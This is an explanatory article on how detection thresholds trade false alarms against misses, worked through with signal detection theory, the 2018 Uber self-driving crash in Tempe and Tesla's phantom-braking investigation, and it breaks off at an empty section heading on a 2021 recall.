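# Detection thresholds and suppressed actions in automated driving and air defense

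## How a threshold trades false alarms against missed threats

A detection threshold is the level of evidence at which a system treats a signal as real, or acts on it. Cars with automatic braking use such thresholds, as do the missile batteries and warships that shoot down aircraft and missiles. A car's software infers danger from camera images, radar echoes and laser range measurements, and an air-defense computer infers it from radar tracks and coded radio replies. All of these inputs are noisy. An overhead road sign can return a radar echo much like that of a stopped truck, and an airliner's track can resemble that of an attacking jet.

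Such a system can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a report of, or action against, a hazard or threat that is not there, as when a car brakes hard on an empty road (phantom braking) or a battery fires at a friendly aircraft. A miss is a failure to report or act on a real one. If the sensors and software are otherwise fixed, changing the threshold to make one error rarer makes the other more common. Uber's engineers faced this tradeoff in the self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Tesla, the US Army with its Patriot missiles, the US Navy and the Israeli military have faced it too, and both kinds of error have killed people.

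The mathematics of choosing a threshold, called signal detection theory, dates from the 1950s. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) considered an observer who receives a fluctuating voltage and has to judge whether it is noise alone or a signal plus noise. Psychologists then used the theory to study hearing and vision, and doctors used it to study diagnosis. In *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) grouped the question "Is that plane intending to attack this ship?" with questions about tumors and explosives in luggage, all of which require a yes-or-no answer based on ambiguous evidence.

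### Overlapping evidence and a cut-off

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* explains the idea with the example of a foggy street, where someone hears what might be footsteps, sees a vague outline, and has to decide whether anybody is there. The theory supposes that the observer combines the clues into one number, the strength of the evidence. This number tends to be larger when a person is approaching than when the street is empty, but it varies from one occasion to the next because the fog, the sounds and the observer's nerves vary. A plot of how often each value occurs in each case shows two overlapping humps, one for the empty street and one for the street with a person on it.

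Inside the overlap, the same value can come from either situation, so no rule can sort those cases without error. The best the observer can do is pick a cut-off and always answer yes above it and no below it. When someone is there, a yes is a hit and a no is a miss. When nobody is there, a yes is a false alarm and a no is a correct rejection.

Moving the cut-off changes all four rates at once. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with breast X-rays. Suppose a radiologist orders follow-up whenever the estimated probability of cancer exceeds 5%, and that this catches 80 of every 100 cancers while falsely flagging 20 of every 100 healthy women. Dropping the cut-off to 2% might catch 95 cancers and flag 50 healthy women. The radiologist's skill at reading X-rays has not changed. Greater skill would mean a smaller overlap between the humps, which is measured separately in the theory. In the standard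 version, both humps are normal distributions (bell curves) of equal width, and d′ ("d prime") is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. A larger d′ means the evidence separates the two situations more cleanly, wherever the cut-off is.

### The rule for the best cut-off

Where the cut-off should stand depends on how common threats are and on how bad each error is. The derivation is short. Let x be the strength of the evidence about one object, and read the upright bar as "given". Acting is the cheaper course, on average, when

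P(threat | x) × cost of a miss > P(no threat | x) × cost of a false alarm.

Nobody knows those two probabilities directly. Tests on known objects show something else, namely how often a real threat produces evidence x and how often a harmless object does. The ratio of these two frequencies is the likelihood ratio, the height of the threat hump at x divided by the height of the harmless hump. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, connects the two: the odds of a threat given x equal the likelihood ratio multiplied by the odds before anyone looked. Substituting and rearranging gives the rule:

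act when the likelihood ratio > (probability of no threat / probability of threat) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

Swets and colleagues credit this result to Peterson and colleagues. In the full version, the cost of each error includes the lost benefit of the correct choice, so "the cost of a miss" means the whole difference between missing a threat and catching it. This matters for brakes and missiles because that difference shrinks as time runs out, and it reaches zero once braking is too late to soften a crash, however certain the evidence.

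The two factors on the right often favor opposite cut-offs. Landy's example is the airport baggage screener. Bombs are extremely rare, which is a reason to require strong evidence before stopping a bag, but a missed bomb can destroy a plane, which is a reason to stop a bag on weak evidence. Experiments suggest that people choose cut-offs badly when one of the two situations is much more common than the other. Anyone who knows a system's cut-off and the base rate (how common real threats are among everything the system observes) can also use the rule to work out the cost ratio that would justify that cut-off. Swets and colleagues point out that any threshold implies some weighing of costs and benefits, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

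### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a system observes 10,000 harmless objects for every real threat. Its evidence follows two normal distributions, one for threats and one for harmless objects, with equal width and peaks 3 standard deviations apart. This is a good detector because, given one threat and one harmless object, it would rank the threat higher about 98% of the time.

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the rule gives a cut-off ratio of 10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the ratio is 100. Landy's formula, d′/2 + ln(ratio)/d′, converts a ratio into a position on the evidence scale, measured in standard deviations above the harmless peak. The table shows the results for a million harmless objects and 100 threats at each setting.

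| | Miss costs 1,000 false alarms | Miss costs 100 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off ratio | 10 | 100 |
| Position of the cut-off | 2.27 | 3.04 |
| False-alarm rate | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| Miss rate | 23% | 51% |
| False alarms | about 11,700 | about 1,200 |
| Threats caught, of 100 | 77 | 49 |
| Real alarms | 1 in 153 | 1 in 26 |

Each column shows the best possible cut-off for its weighting of misses against false alarms, but neither result looks good. In the left column, more than 99% of the alarms are false. In the right column, the system misses half of the threats, and lowering the cut-off to catch more would increase the total harm. An object exactly at the left-hand cut-off is 1,000 times as likely to be harmless as to be a threat, but the rule still acts on it because a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

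Misjudging the harm of a miss relative to a false alarm can make a detection system worse than having none. Suppose a miss does as much harm as 100 false alarms, but the engineers mistakenly use the looser cut-off of 10. The resulting 11,700 false alarms and 23 misses together do as much harm as about 14,000 false alarms. With the correct cut-off, the total is about 6,300. Switching the system off and missing all 100 threats gives a total of 10,000.

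Few alarms are real, mostly because the base rate of threats is low. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that car collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of warnings will be real, even from a sensitive system with few false alarms. Swets and colleagues cite a more extreme case, a plastic-explosives detector that the US Federal Aviation Administration considered. It caught 95% of explosives and flagged 5% of innocent bags, and an analyst estimated that in ordinary use it would produce 5 million false alarms for each bomb. Patriot batteries in the 2003 Iraq war also faced a low base rate, because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles.

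Base rates also differ between settings, so a cut-off that suits one can be badly wrong in another. Manufacturers chose the cut-offs of early HIV tests to suit the screening of donated blood and did not change them when doctors began using the tests on patients. Estimated infection rates ranged from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. Swets and colleagues calculate that the best cut-off ratio falls from about 3,000 to about 1 over that range if the relative weight given to false positives and missed infections stays the same.

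The harm from false alarms and misses is harder to estimate than the example suggests, partly because false alarms change how people respond to the next alarm. Swets and colleagues report that aviation officials have asked whether one true warning in 20 is enough to keep pilots responding quickly. Paté-Cornell (1986), in *Warning Systems in Risk Management*, accounted for this in choosing a threshold, using a model in which people's response depends on their memory of earlier alerts. A false alarm then does more than waste effort, since it also makes a later miss more likely. Such alarm fatigue is part of the debate over Israel's drone alerts.

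### Better sensors, or more time

Only better evidence reduces both errors at once. If a new sensor in the example moved the peaks from 3 to 4 standard deviations apart, the best setting for the 1,000-to-1 case would give 0.5% false alarms and 7.7% misses, down from 1.2% and 23%. The designers could also use the whole gain to reduce one error. In a study that Swets and colleagues describe, general radiologists rated X-rays on a checklist and received a computer's probability estimate. With the false-alarm rate held at 20%, their hit rate rose from 67% to 80%. At the old hit rate, their false-alarm rate would have fallen from 20% to 8%.

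The other way to get better evidence is to wait and look again. *Deferred decision in human signal detection* (Swets and Birdsall, 1967) studied listeners who could choose how many times to hear a possible tone before answering, at a price per hearing. If the observer combines the observations optimally, d′ grows with the square root of their number. Two looks would raise the example's d′ from 3 to about 4.2, and four looks would raise it to 6, where the best cut-off leaves about 0.04% false alarms and 0.4% misses.

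Repeated looks help only if their errors are independent. Random flicker in a radar return averages out, but an error caused by the shape of the scene recurs, and repeated looks reinforce it. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano, 2026) describes this problem in a braking module for a simulated car. Most of the module's false braking came from cars parked at the curb, because the box the software drew around a parked car stuck out into the lane when the car was seen at an angle.

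Waiting also uses up the time left to respond. In statistical theory, an observer who can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough needs about half as many observations, on average, as one who always takes a fixed number. With a deadline, the best policy is to hold the standard of evidence nearly constant until the deadline is close and then relax it quickly, so that at the last observation even slight evidence either way is enough to decide. For a car, the deadline is the last moment at which full braking still prevents the crash. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025), which replays recorded crashes in simulation, treats whatever delayed the brakes past that moment as the probable cause of the crash. The delay can come from a sensor that detected the other vehicle too late or from a rule that holds the brakes back as long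 as the driver could still steer clear.

The earlier a car brakes, the more likely it is that the danger would have passed by itself, for example because the pedestrian stopped at the curb or the other driver turned off. The braking design in *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) therefore waits until the predicted collision is less than a set time away, such as two seconds, even when braking that late can no longer prevent the crash entirely. The problem is worse for earthquake warnings because people need the alert before anyone can tell how strong the quake will be, as Science News' *False alarms may be a necessary part of earthquake early warnings* (2018) explains.

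*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a backup braking system for low speeds that scans the road ahead with a laser ten times a second. Most of its triggers require the danger to persist for two or three scans, so that one noisy reading does not stop the car. But an object that is already close and blocking much of the path can trigger the brakes at once. At 30 km/h a car covers 0.8 meters between scans and needs about 4.6 meters to stop under full braking, so each extra scan uses a fair part of the margin. Uber's 2018 software had a much longer delay, holding back hard braking for a full second.

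### Five places to set the trade

The system described so far has one cut-off, but real systems have several, often chosen by different people. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the functions that engineers can automate into four classes: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The balance between false alarms and misses can shift at five points along that chain: sensor detection, classification criteria, the rule for acting, the operating mode and reliance on a human fallback. Hiratsuka and colleagues' braking module is small enough to show most of these points.

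Thresholding starts with sensor detection. The module's image detector gives each object a confidence score, and the software discards every object that scores 0.5 or less, so later stages never receive it. Radar processors similarly treat echoes below a minimum strength as noise.

The classification criteria are the rules or learned model that assign a type to a detected object. The braking module uses seven types: person, bicycle, car, motorcycle, bus, train and truck. A deer is not on the list, so the car will not brake for one however sharp the image. In air defense, where the types include aircraft and missile, a clearly detected friend can become a target if it is assigned the wrong type. More sensitive detection does not correct these errors.

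The rule for acting decides which recognized objects call for braking or firing. The module's rule uses a corridor of 1.3 meters on either side of the planned path, a minimum required braking force, and a minimum number of sightings. Hiratsuka and colleagues tested nine combinations of these settings on recorded images from 41 simulated runs that ended in a frontal collision and 62 incident-free runs. The loosest combination would have braked at least a second before impact in 36 of the 41 collisions, but it would also have braked in 38 of the 62 incident-free runs. The strictest would have braked in time in 24 collisions and would have braked in 15 incident-free runs. They chose a combination in between, which would have braked in time in 29 collisions and would have braked in 19 incident-free runs.

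The nine combinations of settings do not all lie on a single line from strict to loose. Two of them each braked in 24 clean runs, but one caught 34 collisions in time and the other only 28. Some tuning therefore reduces both kinds of error, as a better sensor would, and the trade-off applies only after those improvements run out. The figures somewhat overstate the module's performance because the team tuned the settings on the same scenes it used for testing.

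The scoring rules of the contest for which the team built the module also influenced the choice, because they favored a car that brakes readily. A run scored zero if the car caused a collision, but a car that braked sharply and got hit from behind lost only the rest of its progress, so a false alarm carried a smaller penalty than a missed threat. Hiratsuka and colleagues warn that the same behavior would be dangerous on a real road.

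Operating mode is a coarser setting than a threshold. A system can be off, on, or automatic, which means that it acts without a person's approval. Switching a system off has the same effect as setting an infinitely high threshold, since it raises no false alarms and misses every threat. With the braking module on, the number of scenes in which the simulated car caused a collision fell from 34 to 11 out of 150, averaged over two rounds. In the first round, the number in which another vehicle hit it from behind rose from 15 to 25. An operator who turns a system off because of its false alarms makes the same trade as an engineer who raises the threshold, but with far less control over the result.

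The human fallback, the person expected to step in when the automation does not act or acts wrongly, is a second detector with their own threshold. Designers can set a strict threshold for the software if they count on a driver to catch what it misses, or a loose one if they count on an officer to veto bad targets. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analyzed the person and the automation as a single system. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports their result that a person with an alarm may do better than a person alone only when the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low. When threats are rare, a designer can usually keep that rate low only by accepting more misses. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, adds that earlier warnings make a driver more likely to avoid the hazard but are more often unnecessary.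 If the software takes longer to confirm a hazard, the driver has less time to respond.

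## Uber's 2018 test car: hard braking held back for one second

Uber's self-driving test cars relied on a vehicle operator, an Uber employee in the driver's seat, to handle emergencies, but their software left the operator almost no time to do so. On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of these cars, a modified Volvo XC90, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never braked hard, and the operator spent most of those seconds looking down.

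Uber made two separate decisions that limited emergency braking in its test car. The first was to disable the Volvo XC90's built-in automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes by itself when a collision appears imminent, whenever Uber's own software was driving. Uber did this because the two systems interfered with each other. The second was to have its own software hold back hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency. Uber called this delay action suppression and added it because of false alarms. People often merge the two decisions when they say that Uber had turned off the car's emergency brakes to avoid false alarms.

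The details come mainly from two reports by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the software worked, and the final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), adds more precise speeds and the board's conclusions.

### The last six seconds

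The car carried a roof-mounted lidar (a laser range sensor), eight radars and eleven cameras, and none of them reported a fault that night. The speed limit was 45 mph. The table is based on the log in the final report.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label given to Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, like all later labels) | Standing still, outside the car's path |
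| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
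| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, with no room left to steer around; suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; suppression ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator turns the wheel, which disengages the software |
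| 0 | 39 | | Impact |

The car slowed from about 45 to 39 mph for a right turn at the next intersection, not in response to Herzberg. The software had planned that slowdown 3.6 seconds before impact. It planned a separate slowdown for Herzberg so late that the NTSB could not tell whether it started before the operator took the wheel. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

### Why the software did not predict the crossing

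The radar detected Herzberg at about 350 feet (107 meters), and the software tracked her until the crash. The failures were in the software's classification criteria and in the path predictions that depended on them.

Uber's software labeled each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or other. It assigned most objects a goal, which it combined with their earlier positions to predict where they would go next. The goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally to continue along that lane. An object labeled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and disregarded it unless it stood directly in the car's way.

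Each change of label erased those earlier positions. When Herzberg's label changed from vehicle to other and back, the software treated her as a new object and predicted that she would stay still. When a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the software used the assigned goal to predict that she would move along the left lane, parallel to the car. Neither prediction included a collision, so the software did not slow the car.

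Uber's software had more than four seconds of repeated observations before it registered an emergency, but it kept discarding them instead of combining them. A record of the pedestrian's positions alone would have shown something moving steadily sideways toward the car's lane, however the software labeled it. A more sensitive braking threshold would have made little difference before the last second and a half, because the predicted paths gave no reason to brake.

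It is less clear why the software never labeled her a pedestrian. The NTSB's explanation was that she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design made no allowance for jaywalking. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* took this to mean that the software could not label anyone a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. Other passages in the NTSB's reports contradict that, explaining that the software did not assign a crossing goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but could still predict a crossing from the person's observed speed if it kept the pedestrian label. The final report's analysis also lists the failure to identify her and the missing jaywalking goal as separate limitations. The missing goal explains why a correct label might not have been enough, but not why the software labeled a woman pushing a bicycle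 a vehicle. On that point, the board mostly notes that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system.

Uber knew that people crossed outside crosswalks, but its software did not account for them. Its backup operators trained with motorized dummies that imitated jaywalkers, and they told investigators that they routinely met real ones. In a one-day count along that stretch of road in June 2018, the city found 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists, although a nearby concert probably raised the number.

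### How action suppression worked

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision required a deceleration above 7 meters per second squared (m/s²), about 0.71 times the acceleration of gravity, or a jerk above 5 meters per second cubed (m/s³). Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes. At the limit of 5 m/s³, deceleration took 1.4 seconds to rise from zero to 7 m/s².

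When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed the planned braking for one second. It sounded no alert when this delay began. During the delay, it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over. If the hazard remained after one second and braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision, the car braked up to those limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It never applied full braking just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

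As written, these rules left little room for emergency braking. A situation counted as an emergency only when braking within the limits could not prevent the collision. A second later, the same hazard would be even harder to avoid because the car would be closer and still moving fast. The car could then brake as hard as the limits allowed only if something had changed, for example because the other road user had moved or the software had revised its prediction. For a real hazard that stayed in the car's way, the design led to an alert and a gradual slowdown, as happened in Tempe.

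Uber's rule required an extra second of confirmation only once it was too late to avoid a collision by braking within the system's limits. Under signal detection theory, the standard of evidence should instead relax as the deadline for acting nears.

### False alarms and the fleet's record

Uber told investigators that it had introduced action suppression because its unfinished software might make extreme maneuvers in response to nonexistent emergencies. The concern was plausible, since Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and one false emergency per hundred trips would have meant 500 sudden hard stops on public roads.

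Two months after the crash, the technology news site The Information reported a similar explanation from inside Uber. According to Fox Business' *Uber self-driving car accident caused by software flaw*, executives believed that engineers had gone too far in tuning the software to react less to objects in the road, such as plastic bags. The Truth About Cars' *Self-driving Uber Vehicle Involved in Fatal Collision Saw, Ignored Pedestrian* (2018) described the aim as a smoother ride with less unnecessary braking. The NTSB's log supports only part of this explanation. The software did delay its reaction, as Meyer (2018) also relayed from The Information in *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn’t Prevent the Deadly Arizona*, but the log never shows it dismissing Herzberg as debris. It kept tracking her and predicted the wrong path.

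Uber might have worried more about braking too much than too little because of its fleet's crash record. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car, 25 times from behind and eight times from the side. Uber cars hit something only twice. One hit a bent post that stuck out into its lane, and the other hit a parked car after the operator swerved away from oncoming traffic. In the remaining two incidents, a passerby damaged a stopped car.

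Rear-end crashes are the harm one would expect from a car that brakes for nothing, but the NTSB did not report how many of the 25 followed hard braking by the Uber car, and drivers also rear-end cars that are driving normally. The record is therefore weak evidence that false alarms were causing crashes. Still, before Tempe, the fleet's crashes had given Uber many examples of the kind of harm that overbraking causes and none of a missed pedestrian. Most of the collisions were minor, according to IEEE Spectrum. A record like this makes it easy to underweight the risk of a rare, fatal error.

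The NTSB accepted that briefly holding back a maneuver "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system under development, since such systems produce false alarms as well as misses. It objected to combining the delay with the rule against braking to soften a crash, in a car with few other safeguards.

### What braking at 1.2 seconds would have changed

The NTSB did not publish an estimate of the impact speed without suppression, but its speed log allows a rough calculation. When suppression began, the car was going 43.2 mph and, based on the recorded speeds, was about 22.3 meters from the point of impact. The calculation assumes that the brakes began engaging at that moment, that deceleration rose at the jerk limit until it reached its cap, and that Herzberg was in the same place when the car arrived.

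| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Estimated impact speed |
|---|---|
| What happened: no emergency braking | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², old jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | about 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², later jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | about 23 mph |
| Up to 9 m/s², jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | about 16 mph |

The last row uses 0.92 times gravity, the average deceleration that police judged the car could reach on that road. The NTSB reported a new jerk limit after the crash but no new cap on deceleration, so the middle rows keep the cap at 7 m/s². All of these figures could be off by a few miles per hour. If the brakes had added to the gentle slowing already under way for the turn, the middle rows would be about 31 and 22 mph.

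Removing the one-second delay alone would have slowed the impact by only about 4 mph, because under the old jerk limit the braking force would still have been building up when the car reached Herzberg. Even that assumes that Uber had also dropped its rule against braking for an unavoidable crash. Raising the jerk limit as well would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to 23 mph. Because energy grows with the square of speed, the car would have had about a third as much energy at impact.

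Earlier recognition would have helped most. From 44 mph, a car braking within Uber's old limits needs about 41 meters to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. If the software had predicted the crossing more than 2.1 seconds before impact, ordinary braking would have stopped the car without an emergency maneuver. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the software was still predicting that a bicycle would travel along the next lane.

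### Volvo's braking system, disabled for other reasons

The XC90's City Safety system used a radar and a camera to detect vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and large animals, and could brake without the driver. It worked normally when a person drove the test car. When Uber's software took over, the Volvo functions switched off automatically, through access that Volvo had given Uber for this purpose.

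Both companies gave the NTSB the same two reasons. Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems tried to brake at once. Neither reason concerns how readily Volvo's system would brake for a nonexistent hazard.

The confusion between the two systems goes back to the early reporting. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, from May 2018, stated without giving a reason that the Volvo functions did not operate under computer control. A later passage said that, according to Uber, its own software did not make emergency braking maneuvers under computer control, to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". A footnote specified that the term "emergency brake maneuver" referred to Uber's system. But Fortune's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still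 Didn’t Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018), a Bloomberg story, reported that Uber disabled Volvo's AEB to reduce erratic behavior, applying Uber's reason for restricting its own software to the Volvo system.

The preliminary report also put the detection of the emergency at 1.3 seconds before impact and the limit for emergency braking at 6.5 m/s², while later reports gave 1.2 seconds and 7 m/s². It stated that the system was not designed to alert the operator, but an alert did sound, though only when suppression ended. In 2019, IEEE Spectrum wrongly reported that the alert came when suppression began.

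Volvo's system might well have saved Herzberg. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in her walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. Even with no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to get out of the way. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

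These results are probably optimistic. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The system's stated top speed for avoiding or softening pedestrian collisions was 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed for most of the approach. Its stated maximum speed reduction for pedestrians, 28 mph, would have left the car moving at about 15 mph, not under 10. But the British organization Thatcham Research got broadly similar results on a closed course, where a standard XC90 of the same model year either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed substantially before hitting it.

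Volvo's automatic emergency braking could not respond to Herzberg because it was switched off. The NTSB found that Uber's replacement software was less capable in some respects, because it limited its braking force and would not brake just to make a crash less severe. No federal rule prevented Uber from switching off Volvo's system, because automatic emergency braking was not required equipment.

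### The operator as the last safeguard

Uber relied on the operator to catch what the software missed. It required operators to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake, and to take control in an emergency. On this trip, the operator's phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward the center console, where the phone was. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. She last looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked back up about one second before it.

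The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. An alert at the start of suppression would have sounded 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to have the same effect and only a moment before the operator looked up anyway. The one-second pause could have helped only if the operator had already seen the danger.

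Uber had reasons to doubt that it could count on this. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, of whom it retrained nine and fired nine. Yet supervisors rarely reviewed the cabin video, usually only after someone reported a possible violation, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings.

In the fall of 2017 Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Until then, a second employee in the passenger seat had recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber said a new tablet made this task simple enough for one person and that the change let it run more test cars. The change also removed someone who might have spotted Herzberg or noticed the driver watching her phone.

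People monitoring an automated system become worse at noticing its errors when those errors are rare, according to research the NTSB cites. This pattern is called automation complacency. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. In a separate statement, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg argued that Uber was complacent too, and removed the second operator because the tests seemed to be going so well.

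### The NTSB's findings

The board determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It also listed three contributing failures by Uber, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture: poor assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency. The other factors it cited were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing.

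The NTSB addressed action suppression in its findings but did not include it in the probable cause. It concluded that the braking design increased the risk of testing on public roads, as did switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them. The NTSB does not assign legal blame. That question fell to prosecutors, who charged the operator.

According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, Uber's self-driving division had a technical team for system safety but no separate operational safety division, safety manager or formal safety plan. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, carried out a safety manager's duties. Suppressing hard braking made some sense on its own if the operator was alert, and so did disabling Volvo's automatic braking if Uber's software or the operator could make up for it. Nobody was specifically responsible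 for considering what would happen if the operator was looking at a phone.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. Its internal review recommended an independent system that would brake automatically in common situations where a collision was imminent. When testing resumed on December 20, 2018, Volvo's warning and braking functions stayed on while Uber's software drove. Resolving the conflict between the two systems had taken about nine months. Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command would take priority.

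The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber ran the crash's sensor data through a September 2018 version of the software. In the replay, that version labeled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it, which prevented the collision. Engineers had good reason to make sure the new software handled this scene, so the replay is weak evidence of how it would handle others. But the result fits the estimate above that ordinary braking would have been enough if the software had recognized the crossing in time.

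Uber also went back to two people per car, installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and created a separate safety department. In 2020 it promised to publish more safety information about its self-driving cars (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*).

Uber first shortened the action suppression delay to less than a second while testing the effects, then eliminated it. The car would now brake hard even when braking could only reduce the severity of a crash, and the jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³. Uber told the NTSB that hard braking for falsely detected emergencies had not increased.

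That statement covers only testing at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, whereas the Tempe cars drove at up to 45 mph. Low speed makes false alarms easier to avoid because the software can track a possible hazard for longer before it has to brake. Under the new limits, a car at 25 mph needs about 11 meters to stop, or one second of travel, compared with 31 meters and 1.6 seconds at 44 mph. Uber also improved its classification and path prediction at the same time, which should reduce both false alarms and misses. The NTSB's reports include no counts of false braking from before or after the change. The result shows that Uber could do without suppression at low speed with better software, but it is still unknown how often the 2018 version would have braked unnecessarily at 45 mph.

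## Tesla: braking for nothing, and hazards not braked for

Tesla's driver-assistance software has made both errors that Uber was trying to balance. Owners have sent in thousands of reports of their cars slowing sharply on clear highways, and other Teslas have crashed into vehicles that the software did not respond to. Investigators could follow Uber's software through one crash almost second by second, but most of the public evidence on Tesla's false alarms comes from owners' complaints, which contain much less information about how the company set its thresholds.

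Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and keeps its distance from the car ahead. Autopilot adds steering within the lane, and Full Self-Driving (FSD), which Tesla now calls FSD (Supervised), also drives on city streets. All three depend on the driver as the fallback. AEB runs separately, whether or not any of them is on.

### Phantom braking in the 2021 and 2022 cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an investigation of phantom braking on February 16, 2022. Complaints to the agency had risen from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by that day. The investigation covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. NHTSA closed it on June 29, 2026, without a recall.

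NHTSA's closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), describes a typical complaint in which a car lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, with nothing ahead in its lane. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes. Losing 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 m/s², roughly half the level Uber's software treated as an emergency.

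NHTSA counted 25,900 reports after removing duplicates, most of them from Tesla's own records. Some cars produced more than one report. The agency lists 3,547 unique vehicle identification numbers, and if that figure covers all the reports, the average car involved produced about seven.

The agency identified no collisions and closed the case because of the "low demonstrated hazard to drivers". A rough calculation supports this for most traffic. If a Tesla slows from 70 to 50 mph in one second, which is at the severe end of the reports, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 4 m/s², the gap between the cars shrinks by about 19 meters. A driver following one second behind starts with a gap of 31 meters and would not hit the Tesla, but a driver half a second behind starts with only 16 meters and would.

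Braking for nothing could do harm even when it causes no crash, because a driver who learns to press the accelerator in response might do the same when the car brakes for a real hazard. NHTSA did not estimate that risk. It also stated that closing the investigation was not a finding that no safety defect exists, and it reserved the right to act later.

NHTSA treated phantom braking as distinct from automatic emergency braking (AEB). Phantom braking happened only while cruise control, Autopilot or FSD was on, whereas AEB always monitors the road and sounds a warning when it brakes. Regulators' tests for false AEB activation therefore cover a different function.

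Tesla released two updates in February and March 2022 that targeted the programming behind the slowdowns. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA also noticed that complaints coincided with publicity, including news coverage, the opening of its own investigation and a Tesla recall in late 2021.

### The October 2021 recall

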